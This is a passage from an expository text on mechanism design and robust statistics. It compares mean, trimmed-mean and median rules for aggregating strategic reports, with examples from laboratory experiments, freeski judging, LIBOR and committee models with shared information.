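The last row of the table has the same result, 40, as the equilibrium of averaging, because when senders report strategically on a bounded scale, the average always equals the median of their true peaks and evenly spaced phantoms.

To prove it for a scale from 0 to 100, let y be the average in equilibrium. Suppose that h senders have peaks above y and l senders have peaks below it. As in the park example, the h senders all report 100 and the l senders all report 0. So y is at least 100h/n and at most 100(n − l)/n. Now combine the n peaks with the n − 1 phantoms 100/n, 200/n and so on, up to 100(n − 1)/n:

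- At or below y, there are n − h peaks and at least h phantoms, making at least n numbers.
- At or above y, there are n − l peaks and at least l phantoms, again making at least n numbers.

The combined list has 2n − 1 numbers. A value with at least n of them on each side, counting ties, must be the median, so the equilibrium result is unique.

For the five residents, the combined list is 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 60, 80 and 90, and the fifth number is 40. If the middle resident's peak were 45 instead of 30, the fifth number would be 45, which matches the result of solving for the reports in the previous section.

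The limits of the scale also affect the result because they determine where the phantoms in the formula lie. On the wider scale from −100 to 200, the phantoms for five senders are −40, 20, 80 and 140, which is why the result was 30. With an odd number of senders, widening the scale far enough in both directions puts half the phantoms below every peak and half above, so strategic averaging gives the same result as the plain median. Lowering the maximum report to 50 moves the phantoms to 10, 20, 30 and 40, which also gives 30 in this example.

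Renault and Trannoy proved the result for weighted averages, including when reports are capped, provided the cap is at least as high as the lowest peak. With weights, the phantoms are running totals of the senders' weights, starting from the sender with the highest peak, so they depend on which sender has which peak. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) also characterised the equilibrium of the plain average and gave precise conditions for it to be unique. Their paper covers the broader family of generalized average rules, which lead to generalized medians.

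Some tax systems work like a weighted average. The main example in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) is a French training tax, which firms must pay but can direct to institutions of their choice. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution even though they could divide it. This is the extreme reporting that the theory predicts, though a firm might also choose one institution to save paperwork.

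When reports from a very large population are averaged with equal weights, the equilibrium result is the number y, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which a share y of the population has a peak above y. Renault and Trannoy used this to calculate bounds on how far strategic reporting can move the average. If the average peak is 0.5, the equilibrium lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, while the median could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Averaging has the narrower range whenever the average peak is between 0.25 and 0.75. The median may still be closer to the average peak in a particular population. For example, if 60 per cent of peaks are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and the other 40 per cent are at 0.4, the average peak is 0.28, the median is 0.33 and strategic averaging gives 0.4.

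A designer who wants the result of strategic averaging can get it by asking for peaks and adding evenly spaced phantoms. The senders then don't need to know one another's peaks or work out an equilibrium. But Rollmann points out in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that, in one dimension, the averaging game's equilibrium is Pareto efficient, while some of the median's untruthful equilibria are not. Renault and Trannoy add that no coalition can gain by departing from an equilibrium of the averaging game.

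The guarantees for medians extend only partly to outcomes with several dimensions, and budget rules need phantoms whose positions depend on the reports. The link with averaging also assumes private values, so it doesn't settle whether to use the mean or the median when senders hold shared information.

### Trimmed means in equilibrium

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, showed that a trimmed mean generally doesn't discourage exaggeration, although many people expect it to because it discards the most extreme reports. Unless the trimming leaves only the median, every sender whose peak differs from the result still reports one end of the scale. This holds in equilibria that no coalition can profitably leave. They considered only these because any trimming allows the same unanimous equilibria as the median.

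The result is again a median with phantoms. If the rule discards the t highest and t lowest reports, phantom k is at 100 × (k − t)/(n − 2t), or at the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. For the five residents:

| Rule | Phantoms | Truthful result | Equilibrium result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 42 | 40 |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
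| Median | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | 30 |

More trimming either moves the equilibrium result towards the median peak and away from the centre of the scale, or leaves it unchanged. A committee that trims reports to get more moderate decisions may therefore get less moderate ones.

### Laboratory evidence

Louis and colleagues tested these three rules on 135 students at the University of Cyprus, with 45 students using each rule. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Each student had an assigned peak, which the others could see, and earned 100 points minus the distance between the result and that peak. The students could watch one another's reports and revise their own for a little over 20 seconds. The average distances were:

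| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result to equilibrium prediction | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Result to truthful result | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Result to median peak | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Report to own peak, all students | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| Report to own peak, middle student | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Report to own peak, two outermost students | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |

The equilibrium predicted the results of both averaging rules better than truthful reporting did. Trimming one report at each end made almost no difference to honesty overall. Under the median, the middle student was close to truthful, but the outermost students misreported about as much as they did under the mean, because their reports rarely affected the result and they had little reason to be careful. A designer who uses the median can therefore trust the result more than the individual reports, which may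 not show what people want.

The mean did better by another standard, with results 8.5 points from the average of the true peaks, compared with 11.2 for the median. But the experimenters deliberately chose sets of peaks for which the rules should give different results, so the gaps would probably be smaller in an ordinary committee. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), keeps the main conclusion that senders polarise at all but the most extreme levels of trimming.

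Strategic reporting may also depend on how easily people can work out what to do. Renault and Trannoy describe an earlier averaging experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, who found no strong misrepresentation and results between those predicted for truthful and strategic reporting. In the Cyprus experiment, the screen showed the provisional result and everyone's payoff as the reports changed, so participants could easily see that exaggerating raised their payoff.

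In a 2018 experiment, Louis and colleagues asked whether people accept a decision more readily under a median rule than under the mean, even if the result is the same. The plain median has a different equilibrium from the mean, so they used a median rule with the same equilibrium. Each group member approved an interval of numbers, which gave one vote to every number in it, and the result was the median of all the votes. For example, if three members approve 0 to 40, 30 to 50 and 30 to 90, half of the votes lie below 40, so the result is 40. In equilibrium, each member approves the result and numbers on their own side of it. With three members, this rule and the mean both lead to the median of the members' peaks and two phantoms at 33 and 67.

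Ninety students took part in groups of three, half under each rule. They made 20 decisions and could then revise each one. To revise a decision, every member proposed a new number, and the computer picked one of the three at random. A student who cared only about money would always have proposed their own peak.

The original decisions were similarly close to the equilibrium prediction, differing from it by 6.5 points on average under the interval rule and 6.7 under the mean. In their revisions, students proposed exactly their own peak more often after the mean (65 per cent of cases) than after the interval rule (41 per cent). When the researchers modelled each proposal as a weighted average of the student's peak and the original decision, the decision had a weight of about 30 per cent after the interval rule and 10 per cent after the mean.

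The researchers attribute the difference to what each student had voted for. About 80 per cent of the interval votes included the result, while votes under the mean were on average about a third of the scale away from it. Students who had voted for something close to the result proposed smaller changes, but whether the rest of their group had done so made no detectable difference. The experiment doesn't show that the plain median would have the same effect as interval voting, since a sender far from the median hasn't approved the result, just as under the mean.

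## Testing a rule for outlier resistance, precision and truthfulness

The median resists outliers, because an absurd report barely moves it, and it is strategyproof, because a sender who wants the result near their own peak has no reason to lie. These are separate properties, though people often treat them as one and call it robustness. The minimum of the reports is strategyproof, like every order statistic, but a single report of −1,000 pulls it far below the other reports. That report has little effect on a trimmed mean, but senders can manipulate a trimmed mean. Precision is also separate, since the mean often comes closer to the truth than the median when senders are honest and their reports are merely noisy.

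### Breakdown point

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted reports that can move the result arbitrarily far. To find it, take n reports, replace m of them with whatever numbers do the most damage, and see how far the result can move:

breakdown point = (smallest m for which the movement has no limit) / n

Corrupted reports here include those caused by typing errors, faulty instruments or malice, and those from machines that engineers call Byzantine participants, which may send anything.

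For the mean, m is 1. For the median of five reports, m is 3, because with only two corrupted reports the median can't lie outside the range of the three honest ones. A trimmed mean that drops t reports at each end breaks down when t + 1 reports are corrupted.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimator averages every pair of reports, including each report paired with itself, and takes the median of those averages. Corrupted reports cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far as long as more than half of the pairs contain only honest reports. If a share ε of the reports is corrupted, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain only honest reports, so ε must stay below 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 per cent.

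Published figures for outlier resistance can differ slightly because some give the largest share of outliers a rule can tolerate and others give the smallest share that breaks it. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) uses the first convention, which gives 0.4 for the median of ten reports, while the second gives 0.5. The difference disappears in large samples.

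The breakdown point measures only unlimited damage, so it can mislead when the scale has limits. One corrupted report can move the mean without limit on an unbounded scale, but if the town accepts only reports from 0 to 100, one sender among a hundred can move it by at most 1 point. The breakdown point can also make a rule with phantoms look safer than it is. The rule with phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 has a breakdown point of 1 because a single honest report keeps the result finite, yet four corrupted reports out of five can push the result up to 80. On a bounded scale, it is more useful to measure how many points one, two or ten corrupted reports can shift the result.

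### Statistical efficiency

*Statistical efficiency* measures how precise a rule is on honest noisy reports, relative to the best available estimator:

efficiency = (variance of the best estimator) / (variance of the rule)

When reports are normally distributed, the mean of n reports is the best estimator, with variance σ²/n. For large n, the variance of the median is 1/(4nf²), where f is the height of the distribution's density at its centre. For a normal distribution, f is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is πσ²/(2n) and its efficiency relative to the mean is 2/π, or about 0.64. The median of 100 reports is therefore about as precise as the mean of 64.

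The median becomes the more precise rule when large errors are common. On the double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the median has half the variance of the mean. On the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still, the mean of a hundred reports is no more precise than a single report, while the median grows more precise as reports are added.

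Heavy tails can also come from a mixture of careful and careless senders. If nine in ten senders make errors with a standard deviation of 1 and the rest make errors with a standard deviation of 3, the mean and the median are almost equally precise, and a moderately trimmed mean is more precise than either.

### Eight rules compared

The table shows how rules for aggregating 100 reports perform on the three tests. The last column assumes that senders know their own peaks and have single-peaked preferences.

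| Rule | Corrupted reports needed to break it | Efficiency on normal data | Strategyproof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | No |
| Median (lower of the two middle reports) | 50 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Midpoint of the two middle reports | 50 | 0.64 | No |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10 at each end | 11 | 0.94 | No |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimator | 30 | 0.95 | No |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Dictatorship of one named sender | 1 | 0.01 | Yes |
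| Constant rule | Never breaks | Ignores the data | Yes |

The two versions of the median differ only in the last column, so the choice between them matters to a designer worried about lying but not to a statistician. Such a designer should check which version the software uses, because statistical packages usually return the midpoint.

The minimum of 100 standard normal reports lies about 2.5 below the centre on average. Its efficiency of 0.05 is calculated after correcting for this offset, which requires knowing the standard deviation. The minimum is useful when the aim is to limit the largest distance between any sender's peak and the result. The midpoint between the lowest and highest peaks minimises that distance but is easy to manipulate. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* reports a result by Procaccia and Tennenholtz that choosing the lowest peak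 at most doubles the smallest achievable worst distance, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee better. In the park example, the midpoint of 50 leaves nobody more than 40 points away, while the lowest peak of 10 leaves one resident 80 points away.

A dictatorship breaks down if the dictator's report alone is corrupted. The constant rule passes the tests for outlier resistance and truthfulness perfectly because it ignores every report. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) similarly notes that when fitting a line to strategic data, a flat line at zero is strategyproof, but a designer also wants statistical efficiency.

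No rule in the table combines high precision with truthfulness, but truthfulness does not limit precision to the median's 0.64. In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis et al. (2016) considered senders who each want the estimate of a population mean to be close to their own value. They showed that when the distribution is symmetric, some truthful estimators dominate the median in mean squared error. For distributions with known limits, symmetric or not, they found the truthful estimators with the smallest worst-case error, which also outperform the median.

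The median is harder to improve on if the aim is to keep the senders' distances from the result small. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) considers a family of measures of overall distance, starting with total distance and giving increasing weight to the farthest senders. For every measure in the family, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better worst-case ratio to the optimum than the median. A designer who cares about accuracy could therefore reasonably choose different phantoms from one who cares about the senders' satisfaction.

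### A worked example with 100 reports

Suppose 100 honest senders report a quantity whose true value is 0, with standard normal errors. In the table below, the first column of figures shows the standard error of the result for these senders, and the second shows it for the mixture of careful and careless senders. The third shows how far the result moves, on average, if the value 10 replaces ten of the standard normal reports. The figures come from large-sample formulas.

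| Rule | Standard error, normal reports | Standard error, one sender in ten careless | Shift when ten reports become 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.134 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10 at each end | 0.103 | 0.114 | 0.21 |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimator | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.21 |

The median moves because ten reports that used to fall on both sides of the centre are now all above it. The new median has 50 of the 90 honest reports below it, which puts it at 0.14 on a normal distribution.

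The trimmed mean discards all ten false reports, but it also discards the ten lowest honest ones, so its result is still too high. If the false value were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would move by 100 and the other three rules would give the same results as before. An eleventh report of 1,000 would then remain after trimming and raise the trimmed mean to about 12.7.

A single bad report can cancel the mean's advantage over the median. When one report is replaced by the value 10, the typical error (root mean square) is about 0.14 for the mean and 0.13 for the median. But the standard error of a trimmed mean or the Hodges–Lehmann estimator is only about 2 or 3 per cent higher than the mean's on clean data, and both still cope with ten bad reports, so either is better than the median if nobody has a reason to lie.

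### Testing a rule for truthfulness

A designer can check outlier resistance and precision by simulation, replacing reports with absurd values in the first case and drawing many sets of honest reports in the second. Truthfulness looks harder to check, because there are so many possible lies. The previous section's formula, median(own report, L, H), gives a shortcut, because every strategyproof rule that uses only peaks must satisfy it. So for any set of reports, the designer can:

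1. Submit the bottom of the scale for one sender, keeping the others fixed, and record the result as L.
2. Submit the top of the scale for the same sender and record the result as H.
3. Submit the sender's peak and check that the result is the median of the peak, L and H.

A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest reports fails this test in the park example. For the resident with a peak of 30, the other reports are 10, 20, 60 and 90. The rule returns 30 if this resident reports 0, 56.7 if they report 100, and 36.7 if they report truthfully. A strategyproof rule would have returned 30 for the truthful report. Under the trimmed mean, the resident can get 30 only by lying, for example by reporting 0.

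The Hodges–Lehmann estimator also fails. It gives 40 on truthful reports, and the same resident can lower it to 35 by reporting 10. One such failure is enough to prove that a rule is manipulable, but a rule that passes on a thousand random sets of reports could still fail on another, so the designer needs a proof that it can't be manipulated.

### Why senders exaggerate under a trimmed mean

When a trimmed mean discards a report, another report takes its place in the average. If the resident at 30 reports 0, the rule discards the 0 and keeps the neighbour's 10, which it would otherwise have dropped. The average of the three remaining reports falls from 36.7 to 30. A report of 10 would have had the same effect, so this resident needs to exaggerate only as far as the cut-off.

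The cut-off moves as others do the same. Starting from truthful reports in the park example:

| Change | Reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is truthful | 10, 20, 30, 60, 90 | 36.7 |
| The resident at 30 reports 10 | 10, 20, 10, 60, 90 | 30 |
| The resident at 60 reports 90 | 10, 20, 10, 90, 90 | 40 |
| The resident at 20 reports 10 | 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 | 36.7 |
| The residents at 10 and 20 both report 0 | 0, 0, 10, 90, 90 | 33.3 |
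| The residents at 60 and 90 both report 100 | 0, 0, 10, 100, 100 | 36.7 |
| The resident at 30 reports 0 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 33.3 |

After the fourth line, no resident can gain by changing their report alone. Three residents report 10 and two report 90, and the rule would discard any single report outside that range. This equilibrium is fragile because if two residents on the same side move outside the range together, the rule discards only one of their reports and counts the other. Some coalition can gain by moving its reports until they reach the ends of the scale, as in the equilibria of the previous section.

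The sequence also shows that while reports are spread out, trimming gives the outermost residents no reason to exaggerate, because the rule already discards their reports. Only residents nearer the middle have a reason to start. Louis and colleagues therefore predict slightly more honest reporting under trimming if people don't quite reach equilibrium. Their laboratory results fit the prediction only weakly, and most reports under both averaging rules were at one end of the scale or the other.

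Trimming has no consistent effect on the result when reports are truthful. In an example from the same paper, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the peaks are 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100. Truthful reports give 33.2 under the mean, 22 under the trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest reports, and 30 under the median. Strategic reports give 36, 33.3 and 30, moving farther from the centre of the scale with each rule. The experiment showed the same pattern, with results on average 15.6 points from the centre under the mean, 20.3 under the trimmed mean and 31.1 under the median. Louis and colleagues also modelled the results of the averaging rules as a blend of the equilibrium and truthful predictions, in which the equilibrium had a weight of 77 per cent.

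In the published version of their paper, Louis and colleagues add the finding that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of the worst-off member. The park example has the same pattern. In equilibrium, the residents' average distance from the result is 26 points under the mean, 24.7 under the trimmed mean and 24 under the median, while the distance for the resident at 90 rises from 50 to 56.7 and then to 60.

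### Ski judges before and after trimming

Sports judges, unlike students in a laboratory, have reputations to protect, and they are supposed to measure the same performance. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied freeski halfpipe, in which judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's result was the mean of five judges' scores. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the rule drops the highest and lowest scores.

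Krumer and colleagues analysed 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs. They compared each judge's score for an athlete from the judge's own country with the other judges' scores for the same run, adjusting for how strict each judge was in each season. Judges gave compatriots an extra 0.365 points without trimming and 0.125 points with trimming, and the latter is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

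The fall of 0.240 points is weak evidence that trimming worked, because its standard error is 0.168 and it could easily be chance. The bonus fell significantly in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105, but barely changed in women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468. The panels also grew when trimming began, and a season later the organisers introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between scores. Most of the judges were different too, as the numbers in each period imply that only 12 of the 55 worked in both.

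Krumer and colleagues suggest that trimming might work because judges care about their reputations. The official results mark each dropped score, so a judge who often favours compatriots is easy to notice. If so, publishing the scores farthest from the rest might also help under a plain mean. The effect would not come from the arithmetic of trimming, which still gives a partial judge a reason to submit the highest score.

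### Biases that most senders share

Outlier-resistant rules assume that the honest reports are the majority. If 60 of the 100 senders with standard normal errors add 2 to their reports, the mean moves by 1.20, the trimmed mean and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator by 1.22, and the median by 1.27. The median does worst here because the larger group contains the middle report. If all 100 senders add 2, every rule in the table except the constant one moves by exactly 2.

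More reports don't help either. With 10,000 senders, the standard error of the mean falls to 0.01, but the mean still estimates the wrong number. No calculation on the reports alone can reveal the problem, because a list in which everyone has added 2 looks exactly like an honest list for a true value 2 points higher. A designer needs outside evidence, such as later outcomes, a few independently verified cases, or knowledge of what the senders gain from a high or low result.

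### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) set the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. According to Louis and colleagues, the calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the banks' quotes and averaged the rest. With 16 banks, that meant dropping the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaging the other eight.

Suppose one of the middle eight banks could honestly quote 3.00 per cent, and the lowest of the four discarded high quotes is 3.04. If the bank quotes 3.10 instead, its quote is discarded and the 3.04 enters the average. LIBOR rises by 0.04/8, or 0.005 percentage points. On a three-month contract covering $10 billion, that is worth about $125,000. Quoting 3.50 would have the same effect. Trimming therefore limits how far one bank can move the rate, but the bank still has a motive to misreport.

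In 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million in penalties to settle with British and American authorities. The authorities found that its derivatives traders had asked the employees who submitted the quotes to raise or lower them to suit trading positions. They also found that the traders had sought help from traders at other banks, and two banks acting together can move a trimmed mean farther than one can.

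They also found that during the financial crisis Barclays managers ordered lower quotes because they believed rivals' quotes were too low and didn't want the bank to look weaker by comparison. This is a different problem, because every bank on the panel had the same reason to appear healthy. If most quotes are too low, the middle half will be too low as well.

Krumer and colleagues quote a 2013 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which still recommended trimmed means after the scandal because they reduce each individual's incentive to manipulate. They also describe a study by Eisl and co-authors (2017), who recalculated LIBOR without dropping any quotes and found that the plain mean would have allowed more manipulation. The comparison measures how far a given false quote moves the rate. Since LIBOR was always trimmed, we can't tell from the data what the banks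 would have quoted under a plain mean.

A median wouldn't have made the quotes honest either. It gives senders a reason to report their peaks, but the banks were asked what it would cost them to borrow. A bank that profits from a higher rate has its peak at the top of the scale, whatever its borrowing costs. If its honest quote is at or below the median, it can raise the median by quoting a rate above it.

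The reform that eventually replaced LIBOR changed the inputs instead. The dollar panel submitted its last quotes in June 2023, and most dollar contracts now use the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by US Treasury securities. The formula is a median weighted by the size of each loan. To push this rate up, a bank would have to borrow at above-market rates in a market of more than a trillion dollars a day. Because the loans are secured, the new rate reflects little of how risky banks consider one another, which the old quotes were meant to capture.

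## Choosing between median and average when senders hold shared information

Under the median, a sender who knows their own peak can safely report it, whatever the others do. But when the peak depends on what the others have found, the sender has to estimate it, and the right estimate depends on the cases in which their report decides the result.

Suppose three committee members each hold a signal between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Let γ be 0.6, so that each member's peak is 0.6 times their own signal plus 0.4 times the mean of the other two. A member with a signal of 80 expects the other signals to average 50, which gives an expected peak of 68. Under the median, however, this member should report 74, because a report sets the result only if it falls between the other two. If everyone reports in the same way, this happens when one colleague's signal is below 80 and the other's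 is above it. Those signals average 40 and 90 respectively, so their expected mean is 65 and the member's expected peak is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 65 = 74. The member can ignore all other cases because a small change in the report has no effect in them.

The best report also depends on what the colleagues do:

| The other two members | Best report for a signal of 80 |
|---|---|
| Reason in the same way | 74 |
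| Report their signals | 72.5 |
| Always report 0 and 100, whatever they find | 68 |

Under a strategyproof rule, the best report would be the same in all three rows. The member may also regret the report afterwards. If the signals are 10, 80 and 90, the members report 18, 74 and 82, and the result is 74. The middle member's peak turns out to be 68, and the member could have achieved that result by reporting 68.

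Gershkov and colleagues credit Grüner and Kiel with the general formula for the equilibrium report under the median:

report = γ × (own signal) + (1 − γ) × (midpoint between the average signal below one's own and the average signal above it)

When signals are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this simplifies to 50 + (1 + γ)/2 × (own signal − 50). The result is then the expected peak of the member with the middle signal. Gershkov and colleagues show that this outcome would beat any other in a majority vote among members who know only their own signals.

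Gershkov and colleagues prove that no rule can always select the median of the members' peaks in equilibrium, unless values are purely private or purely common. A designer could try to do so by collecting the signals, calculating everyone's peak and choosing the median. With signals of 10, 80 and 90, the median peak is 68, while the member with the signal of 90 has a peak of 72. By claiming a signal of 100, that member raises the middle member's calculated peak to 70. Members again have a reason to exaggerate because everyone's report affects the result.

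The problem disappears if each member can have only one of two signals, because nobody can exaggerate. Suppose the signals are 0 or 100, the possible outcomes are 0, 50 and 100, and γ is 0.4. If two members have a signal of 100 and one has 0, the majority's peak is 70, so 50 should win. Gershkov and colleagues describe a series of votes that selects it. The members first vote between the two extremes, 0 and 100, and the chair announces the count. The members learn from the count how many of them hold each signal, so they can all work out their peaks before they vote between the winner and 50. If the chair announces only the winner, or puts the compromise to the vote first, the procedure can select the wrong outcome.

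### Grüner and Kiel's comparison

Grüner and Kiel compared the mean and the median in a model where senders draw their signals independently from the same distribution, and each sender's loss is the squared distance between the result and their peak. Their parameter α measures how much other people's information matters, and it is 0 under private values, where γ is 1. The calculations below continue to use γ rather than α.

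Under the mean, a sender's report counts for one nth of the result, and the sender expects the others' reports to average 50. To bring the expected result to their expected peak, the sender has to report:

report = 50 + nγ × (own signal − 50)

With three members and γ = 0.6, each member multiplies the distance between their signal and 50 by 1.8, so a member with a signal of 80 reports 104. The drawback, as Rausser and colleagues point out, is that the result varies more than it would under honest reporting, because every sender exaggerates the evidence.

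We can judge the two rules by how close their outcomes come to the average peak, which minimises the group's total loss when losses are squared. In this model, the average peak equals the mean of the signals. The mean rule's outcome is nγ times as far from 50 as the average peak is. If values are purely common, γ is 1/n, so the two are equal. As γ rises, the mean rule quickly becomes less accurate. With evenly spread signals, the median becomes more accurate than the mean once γ passes about 0.49 for three senders and about 0.30 for five. This fits Grüner and Kiel's finding that the median does better when interdependence is weak.

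### Averaging with limits on reports

That comparison lets senders report any number, which is the worst case for averaging. *Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar 2015) lets the designer choose which reports to admit, and takes the outcome that is best for the group in total as the target. When the designer chooses the admissible reports optimally and signals are uniformly distributed, averaging is better than the median for any number of senders and any degree of interdependence. For a general class of other distributions, averaging is still better when the group is large.

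The next table shows the size of the effect for three senders with signals spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each figure is the typical (root mean square) distance between the equilibrium result and the average peak. Always choosing 50 would give a distance of 16.7.

| γ | Median | Mean, no limits | Mean, limits 0 and 100 | Mean, best limits | Best limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 100 |
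| 0.5 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 12.5 and 87.5 |
| 0.6 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 15 and 85 |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 18 and 82 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 20 and 80 |

If the designer limits reports to the natural scale of 0 to 100, the median is better when γ is above about two thirds. With the best limits, averaging is better in every row, including the last, where values are private and the median is strategyproof. Adding phantoms at 33 and 67 improves the median's figure in that row to 7.9, still worse than averaging's 6.7. A designer might accept that difference, since with phantoms the senders don't have to reason about anyone else's report.

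In the last row, each sender triples their signal's distance from 50, up to a limit. With limits of 20 and 80, a sender with a signal of 60 reports 80, which is 20 too high, and a sender with a signal of 100 also reports 80, which is 20 too low. The best limits balance the extra exaggeration that wider limits would allow against the additional strong signals that narrower ones would cut off.

Averaging can therefore be more accurate than the median even though every sender misreports. Its error is the average of the senders' individual errors, which are independent and partly cancel. The median equals one report, and the others only determine which one. For the signals of 10, 80 and 90 with γ = 0.6, the average peak is 60. The median gives 74, averaging without limits gives 68, and averaging with limits of 15 and 85 gives about 62.

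In large groups, the two rules use almost the same information. Suppose 101 senders have private values, and their peaks are drawn evenly from 0 to 100. The best limits for averaging are about 25 and 75, and almost everyone reports one of these limits, so the average depends only on how many peaks are above 50. The median of a large group also depends mainly on that number. If 56 peaks are above 50 and 45 are below, the median will be about 55. But peaks above 50 average 75 and those below average 25, so the best guess at the average peak is only 52.7, which is what averaging with limits gives. The median moves too far because a small change in the count shifts the middle of a flat distribution a long way. The median's typical error is 2.8 points, about the same as for always choosing 50, while averaging with the best limits has an error of 1.4.

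This result requires the designer to know where the signals are likely to fall. Suppose the designer sets limits of 25 and 75 for a large group whose peaks are spread evenly between 60 and 80. In equilibrium, about 79 per cent of the senders report 75 and the rest report 25, so the average is 64. The average and median peaks are both 70. A designer with a long record of similar decisions could use Rosar's result, but for a panel facing a new question, the median is probably safer.

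### Yes-or-no questions

The limits of 25 and 75 practically turn the scale into a yes-or-no question. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) reached a similar conclusion from a different model. A decision-maker, such as a local authority setting the level of a public service, wants to choose the average of the residents' peaks. Each resident cares only about their own peak and sends a message. The authority doesn't commit to a formula, so it interprets each message by considering who would send it.

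With two or more residents, no equilibrium reveals every peak exactly. If one did, the authority would believe each report and average them, so a resident with a peak above 50 would exaggerate upward. But for any number of residents, there is an equilibrium in which each truthfully says whether their peak is above or below 50. A resident at 60 says "above" because they want to raise the result moderately, and saying "below" would lower it.

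Finer messages are also possible, but they bunch around the middle. For a survey with five answers, Kawamura calculated which residents would choose each one in equilibrium:

| Answer | Peaks, two residents | Peaks, six residents |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0 to 41.5 | 0 to 47.7 |
| Disagree | 41.5 to 48.8 | 47.7 to 49.9 |
| Neutral | 48.8 to 51.2 | 49.9 to 50.1 |
| Agree | 51.2 to 58.5 | 50.1 to 52.3 |
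| Strongly agree | 58.5 to 100 | 52.3 to 100 |

In the group of six, "strongly agree" means little more than "agree", and 95 per cent of residents choose one of the two extreme answers. Anyone scoring such a survey should give the extreme answers values near 25 and 75 instead of 0 and 100.

Kawamura also shows that allowing more than two answers improves accuracy less as the group grows. Compared with a yes-or-no question, the most informative equilibrium reduces the mean squared error by 43 per cent with two residents, 13 per cent with six and 4 per cent with twenty. A designer with a group of twenty therefore loses little accuracy by asking a yes-or-no question, which is easier to answer honestly.

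The yes-or-no equilibrium also exists when the authority doesn't know how the residents' peaks are distributed. This matters for a large referendum because an authority that knew the distribution could choose a nearly ideal policy without asking anyone.

### Why narrowing the scale helps in some models and not in others

Rausser and colleagues found no benefit from narrowing the scale on their boards with mirror-image biases. They contrast this with work by Rosar and Kawamura, which suggests that restricting reports can reduce information loss, and attribute the difference to the models' assumptions about bias.

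In Grüner and Kiel's model, as in Rosar's and Kawamura's, senders are alike until they receive their signals. A sender exaggerates upward after a high signal and downward after a low one. Exaggeration therefore moves reports away from the centre, and limits on reports bring the most exaggerated ones closer to the truth.

On Rausser and colleagues' boards, each member has a fixed bias and shifts every signal by the same amount. Because members don't stretch their signals, a limit on reports corrects nothing and only hides differences between strong signals.

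The type of bias also determines whether yes-or-no questions work in large groups. In the earlier example, where a sender wants the average of everyone's evidence plus 2 points, senders stop answering honestly when there are more than 25 of them. Kawamura also considered senders with a known bias, but each of them wants a result near their own position plus the bias, rather than the group's average plus the bias. In a group of 100, a bias of 2 only moves the cut-off for saying "yes" from 50 to about 48. A resident with a peak of 20 still wants a lower result, however large the group is.

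Kawamura's scheme also fails when the bias is large enough. With six senders and a bias of 42, every sender with a signal above about 4 says "yes". Above a bias of about 46, the honest distinction between "yes" and "no" disappears.

Most real committees probably have both problems. A board member may favour a project from the start and also overstate whatever they find. Where the true values later become known, the designer can tell the two problems apart by plotting past reports against them. If the line is too steep, the sender exaggerates in both directions, and tighter limits should help. They won't correct a constant gap, which comes from a fixed bias, so in that case the designer should look at who is on the panel.

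### Rules that punish too much agreement

The mean and the median never fall when a sender raises their report. A decision-maker who can commit to any rule may do better with one that lacks this property. *Divide or Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025) and its later version, *Divide and Confer* (2026), study a receiver who must accept or reject a proposal. Each sender holds an independent piece of evidence, so the receiver can't use one sender's report to check another's. The proposal's value depends on the total evidence. The senders share a bias towards acceptance, so for some middling totals they want the proposal accepted and the receiver doesn't. The receiver can't pay or fine the senders.

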